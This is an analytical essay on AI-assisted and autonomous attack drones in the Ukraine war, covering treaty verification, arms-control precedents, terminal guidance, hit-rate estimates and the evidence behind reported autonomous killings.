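Even a government that wanted to comply would have trouble checking whether its enemy did. The ICRC's rules would permit a drone whose camera sends pictures to an onboard computer, where one program recognises vehicles and draws a box around each. The pilot picks a box, and another program keeps the drone pointed at it. An engineer could turn this drone into an autonomous weapon just by making the software pick a box itself, for example the one with the highest confidence score. The airframe, camera and computer can stay the same.

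An inspector visiting the factory would therefore see nothing forbidden. He could ask to read the software, but few armies would agree, because code that shows what a drone recognises helps an enemy fool it. Even if one did, engineers could change the software the next day. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the same difficulty inside the American military, whose procedures treat a weapon as fixed even though an update a week after approval could greatly expand what it can do.

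A witness at the front who sees a drone fly into a truck cannot tell whether a person or the software chose the target, so investigators have to rely on the wreckage. Even if they recover the software from a surviving memory chip, they may find no operator's log or video of the attack if the drone flew without a data link, as Small Wars Journal notes. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no radio antenna, which suggests that no pilot was steering it by radio at the end, but somebody could have loaded a picture of the target before launch. TechRadar's article says in one place that the drone chose its final target and in another that an operator had already picked it.

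A ban on chemical weapons is easier to check than a limit on drone software. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent in soil or blood, and making it in quantity requires special equipment. A change in a drone's software leaves no comparable trace.

However, it is much harder to hide a thousand forbidden attacks than to hide one. If investigators can prove any given attack with probability q, and an army carries out n of them, the chance that they prove at least one is

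1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If investigators can prove only one attack in 200, the chance that they will have proved at least one is about 5 per cent after 10 attacks, 39 per cent after 100 and more than 99 per cent after 1,000. This assumes that the attacks are independent, so an army could lower these chances by fitting every drone with a memory that erases itself. But investigators could also learn from captured drones, prisoners and defectors. Under a treaty, they would probably miss a small secret test but have a good chance of exposing use on a scale that could change a war.

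Exposure may not deter violations, though. Russia already faces heavy sanctions, so proof of another violation might do it little further harm. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from democracies whose voters would care about a violation, so the same evidence would hurt it more. The best version of the claim that limits bind only those who obey is that the treaty could have the same wording for both sides and still restrain one far more than the other.

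### Logs, tests and rules on use

Better records would help investigators. *Whose Decision Was It?*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, explains that responsibility is fairly easy to trace when each person in a small drone team confirms an attack and the team records it. It is harder to trace with a swarm, where commanders expect to lose many drones and need only enough to get through.

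Before launch, the crew sets the drone's search area, time limit and types of target. A computer on the ground could store these settings in a form that nobody could alter unnoticed, and neither jamming nor the drone's explosion would affect the log. But the army under suspicion would keep the log, and an army that lies about its attacks could also hide or destroy its records. Logs would therefore do more to help honest governments discipline their own crews than to expose dishonest governments.

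Small Wars Journal proposes that the United States promote international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability, because adversaries may ignore or evade a total ban. They could ignore a testing standard just as easily, but standards are still attractive because a state loses little by following them alone. An army that tests its software properly gets drones that waste fewer attacks, whether or not its enemy does the same. But if it gives up drones able to hunt soldiers, it is at a real disadvantage against an enemy that keeps them.

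Rules on use avoid part of the inspection problem. Under a ban on autonomous attacks near civilians, investigators could start from where the drone went. They would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous, unless the rule covered every drone with target recognition. Proving autonomy is difficult under the description that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026, because it depends on what a weapon can do, and engineers can change that with an update.

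In the same negotiations, according to RBC-Ukraine, the United States and Russia removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The requirement covered how drones are used, so both states could have obeyed it without redesigning any. Their resistance suggests that the difficulty of verification is not the only obstacle to agreement.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and chemical weapons

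Opponents of new limits often say that bans on useful weapons fail. The closest precedent for a ban on a new technology is the CCW's 1995 protocol, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon, and the United States had its own programme, which it cancelled that year. The protocol sets up no inspections, and inspectors would face much the same problem as with drones, because soldiers routinely carry lasers to measure distance and mark targets. Yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

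The most likely explanation is that armies gave up very little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. No army had trained large units to use the weapon or built its defences around it, so none had to replace it.

Landmines are a harder case. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines over large areas, some of its neighbours decided that keeping to the ban was too risky. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had voted in favour in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, and the other four had abstained.

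Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wrote that clause to stop governments from dropping the rule when it mattered most, but Ukraine's announcement shows that the clause does little to restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake. The United States had already begun supplying Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in late 2024.

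This is strong evidence for the opponents' view, but it does not show that the ban was useless. About 160 states remain in the treaty, and the mines their armies destroyed cannot injure anyone. States agreed a similar treaty outside the CCW in 2008, banning cluster munitions, as described in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Lithuania left that treaty too, in March 2025.

The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and nearly universal membership. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* summarises its mixed record as of December 2024. The General Assembly condemned the use, since 2012, of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom, and against Alexei Navalny in Russia. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 Syrian production facilities but still could not accept Syria's declaration of what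 it owned as accurate and complete. Russia, the United States and Libya missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their stocks, though all three later finished destroying what they had declared.

So even a treaty with inspectors has not prevented every attack. But no state has again used gas as an ordinary weapon of war on the scale of 1914 to 1918. The law is only part of the reason. Gas drifts with the wind, troops with masks can survive it, and an enemy can retaliate with gas of its own. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war, reserved the right to retaliate, so for them the rule amounted to a promise not to use gas first. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar rule for attacks on soldiers, but it would be wrong to extend it to attacks on civilians, whom the law protects whatever the enemy does.

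Whether a ban holds seems to depend more on how much a frightened government thinks it gives up by obeying than on how easy violations are to detect. States have been leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines, which anyone who digs one up can identify, while the ban on blinding lasers has held best even though nobody inspects for them. Mines are cheap and help a small army hold a long border, and autonomous drones may offer similar advantages.

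The parts of the ICRC's proposal differ a good deal in how much an army would give up by obeying them. It would give up little by accepting a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, because those weapons endanger its own troops too. It would give up more by accepting limits on using autonomous drones in inhabited towns, but those limits would not apply to much of the front. Ukraine and its neighbours would give up the most by accepting a ban on drones that hunt soldiers in trenches, and judging by the landmine treaty, this is the part they would be most likely to refuse or abandon.

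## How much of an attack the drones in Ukraine carry out themselves

The limits that the ICRC proposes would not apply to most of the drones in Ukraine, because a person still steers them into the target or marks the target beforehand. But software has taken over parts of the attack, especially the last few hundred metres of the flight, where the radio link is most likely to fail.

### One attack, step by step

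Suppose a crew wants to destroy a supply truck eight kilometres away. The crew launches an FPV drone and flies it across the front line. The pilot searches a road through the drone's camera, recognises one of the vehicles as a military truck and decides to attack it. The drone flies at the truck and explodes on impact. The table shows who or what usually carries out each of these steps with four kinds of drone.

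| Step | Piloted by radio | Piloted by fibre-optic cable | With terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes helped by software | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software, in an area the crew sets |
| Recognition | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes helped by software | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
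| Final approach | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detonation | Fuse | Fuse | Fuse | Fuse |

Fuses automated the last step, detonation, long before drones existed, and people don't generally consider artillery shells to be robots on that basis. The legal and moral argument is mostly about the choice of target, which the pilot makes in every column but the last.

In an attack with terminal guidance, software usually flies the drone for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, as Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. FPV drones fly 5 to 15 kilometres on average, according to CSIS's transcript of a public event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). If software flies the last 500 metres, that is about 3 to 10 per cent of the distance.

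Software does far more of the flying on long-range drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) covers attacks on targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. For the study, Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. A route can have over 1,000 waypoints, and software keeps the drone on it by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. But people choose the target before launch, and the operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages. In 2025, operators still steered the Lyutyi, a drone known for hitting Russian oil refineries, mostly by hand during the final approach. By June 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to software for the final approach too, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range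 drone strike system* (2026).

The share of an attack that software carries out is a poor guide to whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone can cross half of European Russia under software control without choosing a target, while an autonomous weapon might search a single street for one. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a Ukrainian minister's claim that an interceptor drone automated 95 per cent of an attack on a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone. If the operator's one click approved the target, a person was still in the loop, but the remaining 5 per cent hardly matters if the software could have attacked without that click.

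### Why jamming moves work onto the drone

A pilot needs a radio link to receive video and send commands. A jammer drowns out the signal by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones as well. Even without a jammer, a hill or a building can block the signal as the drone descends towards its target.

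Delay is also a problem. Bondar's interviewees described lags of two to three seconds between the drone and its pilot. A vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot may be steering towards a place the vehicle has already left. A computer on the drone avoids most of this delay.

The farther the jamming reaches, the more of the flight software has to take over. If a jammer covers 300 metres around a truck, the pilot can mark the truck from 500 metres and let software fly the rest. If the jamming starts several kilometres away, the link fails before the pilot can see the truck. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, can hold the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone until the pilot regains the link on the other side. But if the jamming also covers the target area, terminal guidance no longer helps, and the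 crew needs either a link that nobody can jam or software that finds the target by itself.

A fibre-optic cable provides such a link. The drone unwinds it in flight, and it gives the pilot a better picture than radio does. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres, though the weight of the cable reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale, against the Ukrainian forces that had entered its Kursk region in 2024. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia has also turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*).

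Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to automate, but it doesn't force them to build autonomous weapons. A crew that switches to cable avoids the jamming and keeps a human pilot in control until impact. Bondar called the cable a much simpler solution than AI. But cable doesn't ease the shortage of pilots.

### How software holds on to a target

NPR watched a crew from The Fourth Law, one of Yaroslav Azhnyuk's two companies, test terminal guidance in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot steered the drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, and a red flash on his screen showed that the drone had locked on. Then he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

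In the simplest form of this, the pilot marks a small patch of the camera image. Software then looks near the same place in the next image for the patch most like it. If the patch has moved left of where it should be, the drone turns left. The software repeats this many times a second until the drone reaches the target.

Such a program does not need to recognize a truck to follow one, and it would follow a bush or a cow just as well if the pilot marked it. The pilot still decides what is worth attacking, which is a good reason for the Pentagon and the ICRC to treat this kind of software differently from a weapon that selects its own target.

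The software's simplicity also explains its failures. A truck that fills 20 pixels at the start fills the whole picture at the end, so the software has to keep updating its record of what the target looks like. If fog or smoke hides the truck, or the truck passes another of the same colour, the software may follow the wrong part of the picture. A fast vehicle that turns sharply can leave the camera's view. The Fourth Law reduces some of these errors with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which repeatedly locates the target's edges.

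Precision is limited even when the drone stays locked on its target. Drone operators told Bondar that the current systems hit within a "reasonable impact radius". They will probably strike the tank or trench but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. With the VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections during the approach, but only while the radio link works.

A drone flying at 25 metres a second, for example, covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the link has failed, the pilot can't redirect the drone or call off the attack when a bus pulls up beside the truck during those seconds. With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but has to commit to it a little earlier than in a piloted approach.

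### What the recognition models learn

Developers train a model to recognise targets such as trucks by showing it many labelled pictures, from which it learns which patterns go with which label. On the drone, the model detects an object, classifies it, and then tracks it from image to image. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that the software compares images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does.

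The models are small because they have to run on cheap chips in aircraft that usually fly once. Azhnyuk told NPR that they are very different from the AI in the data centres that run Claude, and compared them to calculators. He sells the drones, so he has a reason to make them sound harmless, but Bondar's study supports him on the size of the models. Ukrainian engineers mostly take free, publicly available vision models and retrain them on footage from the war. The drone specialist David Hambling told Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race* that Ukraine's drone footage amounted to 228 years of video in 2024, or about two million hours.

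A small model tends to work well only in conditions like those it learned from. In 2022 a group of volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained models on film from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads. Those models became much less useful when the Russians withdrew from the north and the fighting moved to fixed front lines. The team now had film from drones, which showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes. It found that several models, each specialised for one type of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Some developers even train a model for a single sector of the front.

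The Avengers team tests models on a separate set of pictures not used in training, including tanks under camouflage, in bushes or behind anti-drone nets, and counts the false alarms. The test is sensible, but the enemy changes its camouflage after the pictures are taken. Bondar's study reports that AI can spot decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the things that confuse it. Both can be true, since a model may recognise one inflatable tank and miss a newer one. Snow, rain, darkness and dense streets also make recognition harder.

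Engineers have extended the range at which drones can recognise targets from about 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, or two in ideal conditions, according to CSIS. A Ukrainian system called ZIR can distinguish between infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. But the two armies use some of the same vehicles, and it can be harder to tell which side a soldier is on than to tell that he is a soldier. Bondar told GZERO Media that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but a person was checking, so nobody died.

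At the time, the Ukrainian forces Bondar spoke to did not let software decide to strike, because it made too many mistakes. They left that decision to a person mainly to protect their own troops. This is a weaker safeguard than a moral objection, since better software would remove the reason to leave the decision to a person.

### How much more often guided drones hit

The best-known figures come from Bondar's study. She reports that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews can therefore often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine.

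These two claims are consistent. The chance of at least one hit follows the same formula as the chance of proving at least one forbidden attack. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, eight drones give a chance of 73 per cent and nine give 77 per cent, about the same as one drone with a hit rate of 75 per cent. The formula assumes that each drone hits or misses independently of the others, which is doubtful when the same jammer stops them all. In that case, sending more piloted drones helps less than the formula implies, and guidance helps more.

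But the agreement shows only that the numbers are consistent, and they might all come from the same rough impression. Bondar took them from interviews with people from several military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. Nobody appears to have sent guided and unguided drones against similar targets in similar weather and compared the results. Crews may keep their guided drones for large vehicles in the open, which are easier to hit. The figures also measure hits, and a tank hit in the wrong place may drive away.

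The comparison also depends heavily on the pilot. Bondar's interviewees put the success rate of most FPV missions at 10 to 15 per cent, but that of the best pilots at 30 to 50. At 40 per cent, a crew needs three ordinary drones to have a better chance of success than one guided drone at 75 per cent. Guidance therefore saves an expert two drones and an average pilot about seven. Helping average pilots more than experts may be its most important effect on the army as a whole. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less, so far more of them can get results that used to take long practice.

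The Fourth Law claims that its module multiplies the hit rate by two to five, according to Hindustan Times. That would raise an average crew's rate from 15 per cent to between 30 and 75 per cent. An expert's rate of 40 per cent could not increase fivefold, because it would have to reach 200 per cent. CSIS says in its study that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the midpoints of the study's two ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, imply a factor of five.

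Ukraine has since held at least one proper test. In September 2026, its Ministry of Defence published the results for seven manufacturers in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. (Brave1 is the government's programme for defence technology companies.) Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

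A system that hits with probability h passes such a test with probability 3h² − 2h³. If all seven systems had a hit rate of 50 per cent, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6 per cent. At a hit rate of 75 per cent, it would be about 70 per cent. So the result fits Bondar's figure quite well, at least on a test range. The ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather, and nobody was shooting at the drones.

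### What a hit costs

Even if the true improvement is much smaller, guidance is probably worth buying. In 2025, Bondar put the price of The Fourth Law's module, a camera and small computer that manufacturers add to an existing drone, at $50 to $100. In October 2026, Hindustan Times gave a starting price of $150 and the company's estimate that this adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost. At $150, that estimate fits drones costing $750 to $1,500, but not the cheapest ones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* reports a price of $448 for a complete FPV drone with the module.

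The average cost of a hit is the price of one drone divided by its hit rate. The table uses the $448 drone and an assumed price of $400 for a similar one without guidance.

| Drone and crew | Hit rate | Drones needed for roughly a 75% chance of a hit | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, average pilot | 15% | 8 or 9 | $2,667 |
| Unguided, expert pilot | 40% | 3 | $1,000 |
| Guided, low end of The Fourth Law's claim | 30% | 4 | $1,493 |
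| Guided, middle of the CSIS range | 75% | 1 | $597 |

For an average pilot, the module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15 to 17 per cent, so an army can order more modules without knowing whether the real rate is 30 or 75 per cent. Estimating AI's effect on the war requires a more precise figure, because the number of people killed and vehicles destroyed depends on it.

### What share of the drones uses AI

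According to CSIS, Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI functions, about half of one per cent of the total. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number with AI might be much higher, because she counted only drones that definitely used AI guidance.

She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that this would increase killing power twelvefold. The arithmetic does not support this. If half the drones became four times as likely to hit and the other half did not improve, the same number of drones would score two and a half times as many hits.

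Ukraine probably fell far short of that goal. Bondar said at the CSIS event that it planned to produce up to five million drones in 2025, and Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the defence ministry counted 819,737 successful strikes that year, all confirmed on video. That is a hit rate of about 16 per cent, close to Bondar's rate for drones without guidance. If half of the drones had hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, there would have been about 2.25 million hits. The comparison is rough, because some drones only carry cameras, some were still in storage, and a bomber can strike more than once. But such a large gap suggests that far fewer than half of the drones had guidance, or that guidance worked much less well than Bondar's interviewees believed.

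AI guidance did spread. The website Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In September 2026 the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry did not give the number for January, so the claim could describe a rise from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. The monthly total of successful strikes by drones of all kinds also rose, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, according to Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*.

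For a cautious reading of the ministry's claim, suppose that only 0.5 per cent of the drones had AI guidance in January 2026, the same share as in 2024, and that each of these was five times as likely to hit as the others. They would have made about 2,600 of January's successful strikes. Ten times that number is about 13 per cent of the June total, and would require about 3 per cent of the drones to have AI guidance.

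A more generous estimate starts from production capacity. Ukraine can build more than eight million FPV drones a year, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), or about 670,000 a month. If Ukraine used that many in June, its hit rate was 30 per cent. If AI guidance alone had raised the rate from 15 per cent, a quarter of the drones would have had to use it. Some of the rise must have come from the spread of fibre-optic cable, which would lower that share, but factories may have built fewer drones than they could, which would raise it.

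These figures are consistent with a share of between 3 and 25 per cent by the middle of 2026. The range is wide, and nearly all the numbers behind it come from a government at war. One reason to doubt much higher values, at least for the National Guard, is that seven in ten of its drones fly on a cable, which already protects the pilot's link from jamming.

Other official numbers don't measure what share of drones use AI. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI systems that units use to strike targets and more than 200 companies that make AI drones, but the number of drones that carry each system may vary widely. The ministry's goal is for every drone at the front to have AI. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, a market study from March 2026, found that military AI in Ukraine still mainly kept a human in the loop.

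Russia's share is even less certain. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that strikes a target after an operator has chosen it. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Russia has since put software that can recognise and track targets on its jet-powered Geran-4 drones, but a Ukrainian air force colonel said the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to judge.

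### Piloted drones mistaken for autonomous ones

Nobody appears to have counted how often people cite a remotely piloted drone as an autonomous weapon, but the estimates above give some idea of the risk. If at least three quarters of the drones lack even terminal guidance, someone who picks a video of a drone attack at random and presents it as an example of AI in use will usually be wrong, and will be wrong far more often if they claim that the drone chose its own target.

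Some of the confusion comes from how the people who build and use the drones describe them. Ukraine has no official definition of autonomy, and Bondar found that Ukrainians often call a drone "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is on board or that it has some automatic function. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, said at the CSIS event that Russians use "swarm" for any group of drones, and that each drone almost always has at least one operator.

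News reports can also overstate how much the drones do themselves. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) pointed out that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", and that people had steered the robots by remote control in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024. The ministry wrote of its September test that a human decides on the strike. RBC-Ukraine's headline said that the drone finds and destroys the target itself, although the article described the guidance test accurately. An AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), called the drones capable of "autonomously detecting and striking" moving targets and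 left out the human decision.

Bondar told GZERO Media that she wrote her study partly because Ukrainian troops kept telling her how different the articles they read were from what they saw at the front. She concluded in 2025 that no system in the war yet found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. The Decoder repeated that conclusion in April 2026, but it was becoming out of date. By late May, analysts were describing the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that uses its own software to find Russian vehicles after crews launch it towards an area (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

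## Attacks in which software is reported to have chosen the target

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) revised her earlier conclusion and judged that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. In June a Ukrainian drone maker said that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. In August The New York Times reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Nearly all the evidence for these cases comes from Ukrainians, who have access to the wreckage and witnesses but are also a party to the war.

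### What an investigator has to prove

To show that software chose a target, an investigator has to rule out both a pilot who steered the drone at the end of its flight and a planner who picked the same object before launch. The pilot is easier to rule out, because a drone with no antenna, modem or spool of cable cannot send a pilot video.

It is harder to rule out that a person chose the target before launch than to rule out that a pilot was flying the weapon. A cruise missile has no pilot, but people do not usually say that it chooses its target, because someone entered the target beforehand. A small drone can work the same way if its crew loads a photograph of a particular building.

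A weapon's onboard computer does not show whether software chose the target. Investigators have found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and computer vision, in several Russian weapons. It can run a program that looks for targets, but it can also just navigate towards a target that people chose. One of the weapons is the MS001 drone, which a Ukrainian general described as able to decide and strike without outside commands, but TechSpot reports that it also sends back data in real time. Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, according to The Insider.

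The drone's software is better evidence. A list of object types in it, such as "military truck" or "person", shows what the drone could recognise, but a piloted drone may carry a similar list to help its pilot. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a drone with no link to a pilot attacking something that nobody could have chosen at launch, such as a truck that drove up ten minutes later.

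Video can also be evidence against a claim of autonomy. Descriptions of the upgraded Lancet, a Russian attack drone, suggest that software plays a decisive part in its final approach, and the manufacturer says a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. But Ukrainian specialists told Bondar's institute, CSIS, that the manoeuvres in the video looked more like a human pilot's.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

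Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones in Ukraine, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London that a crew tested ten small quadcopter drones in 2024 by sending them towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026 under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets.

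After launch, the crew had no connection to the drones and no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

If this happened as he describes, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under both the ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's, because software chose which men to attack within an area the crew had selected. The test was also about as indiscriminate as possible. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

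Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the killings. He offered no video, wreckage or software, and the reports name no unit or second witness. He may not have first-hand knowledge, since *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) notes that the test did not involve his current company, Aero Center. The Small Wars Journal article says that he "confirmed" the killings, but there is no other account for him to confirm, and the article later adds "if true". Gerald Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal in August that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

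The claim that the test killed these men is an inference. The two armies were fighting hard over this part of the front, so shells, mines or piloted drones could have killed them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all such areas already contained two bodies and a wrecked truck. Finding that scene would then at most double the odds that the test had worked, even if a successful test always left one. Pictures taken just before the attack would make the inference much stronger, but the reports do not mention any.

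Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules against autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the same event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. An account of autonomous drones working is useful to both the government and the companies in that discussion.

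On the other hand, the story embarrasses Ukraine abroad, where its diplomats emphasise the role of people in the use of force. The result was also modest for a sales pitch. Two soldiers and one truck amount to at most three successful attacks by ten drones, or one if the soldiers were in the truck. A hit rate of 10 to 30 per cent is about what average pilots achieved with ordinary FPV drones. It does not support Kokhanovskyy's claim that "everything it sees will be killed". One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

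The unit's own records could settle whether the test happened as described. They might show that pilots steered the drones, or that no such mission took place. Nobody has yet produced records or footage, so the account is plausible but rests on the word of a man with a stake in it.

### The V2U and its missing modem

The evidence about the V2U is much better, because Ukrainian specialists have taken several apart. The V2U is a small Russian drone with a warhead of about three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. It carries a Jetson Orin computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in pictures.

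Bondar's judgement depends mainly on a change in the V2U's design. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator could at least sometimes have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them. They navigated with a laser altimeter and other onboard sensors.

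As evidence that the armed V2U chooses its targets, Bondar relies on the recovered software and on how the drones behaved in the air. The missing modem does not show this by itself, since a drone that flies to a fixed point needs no modem either. Russia also has a version that carries extra batteries in place of the warhead and lands by parachute, apparently to bring back pictures.

The report that most strongly suggests autonomy concerns seven V2Us in May 2025. They reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked together. This is close to the best kind of evidence, because a planner could hardly have known that those vehicles would be there. But Russian operators could probably still intervene in May. The V2Us whose lack of a modem rules out an operator came later. If the May drones had the same equipment as those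 recovered in June and July, an operator might have seen the vehicles and redirected the group.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who had inspected several V2Us, estimated in mid-May 2025 that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A modem would have helped with that training, since developers can learn little from a drone that destroys itself unless it sends data back first. They may have removed the modem once they trusted the software, or because Ukraine could jam it.

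Bondar also describes coloured markings on the drones' wings, which may help them recognise one another and fly as a group without radio, though she acknowledges that she is inferring this from pictures. Soldiers paint aircraft for many reasons, and the case for autonomy does not depend on the markings.

Ukrainian intelligence has reasons to make the V2U sound alarming, partly because the drone's Western parts support the case for stricter sanctions. Bondar, however, seems sceptical of such claims. She doubts the one about the Lancet, and concludes that the Russian company Kronshtadt probably never got its much-advertised drone swarms beyond the concept stage. She writes "likely" about the V2U, which seems right. She would have to withdraw that judgement if the software turned out to attack only objects whose pictures the crew had loaded beforehand, or if specialists found a receiver they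 had missed.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The drone was a modified Molniya, a cheap aircraft of foam and plywood that Russia launches in large numbers. Molniyas normally use terminal guidance, with a person choosing the target, so investigators needed specific evidence that software had chosen the target in this attack.

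Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian experts found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could view its stored pictures of the terrain and read its code, which they said showed the types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that the missing antennas first made air-defence commanders suspicious, and that the debris was examined afterwards.

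Together these findings make it very unlikely that a pilot was in control. Control through a fibre-optic cable would also explain the missing antennas and the radio silence, but it would leave a spool in the wreckage, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

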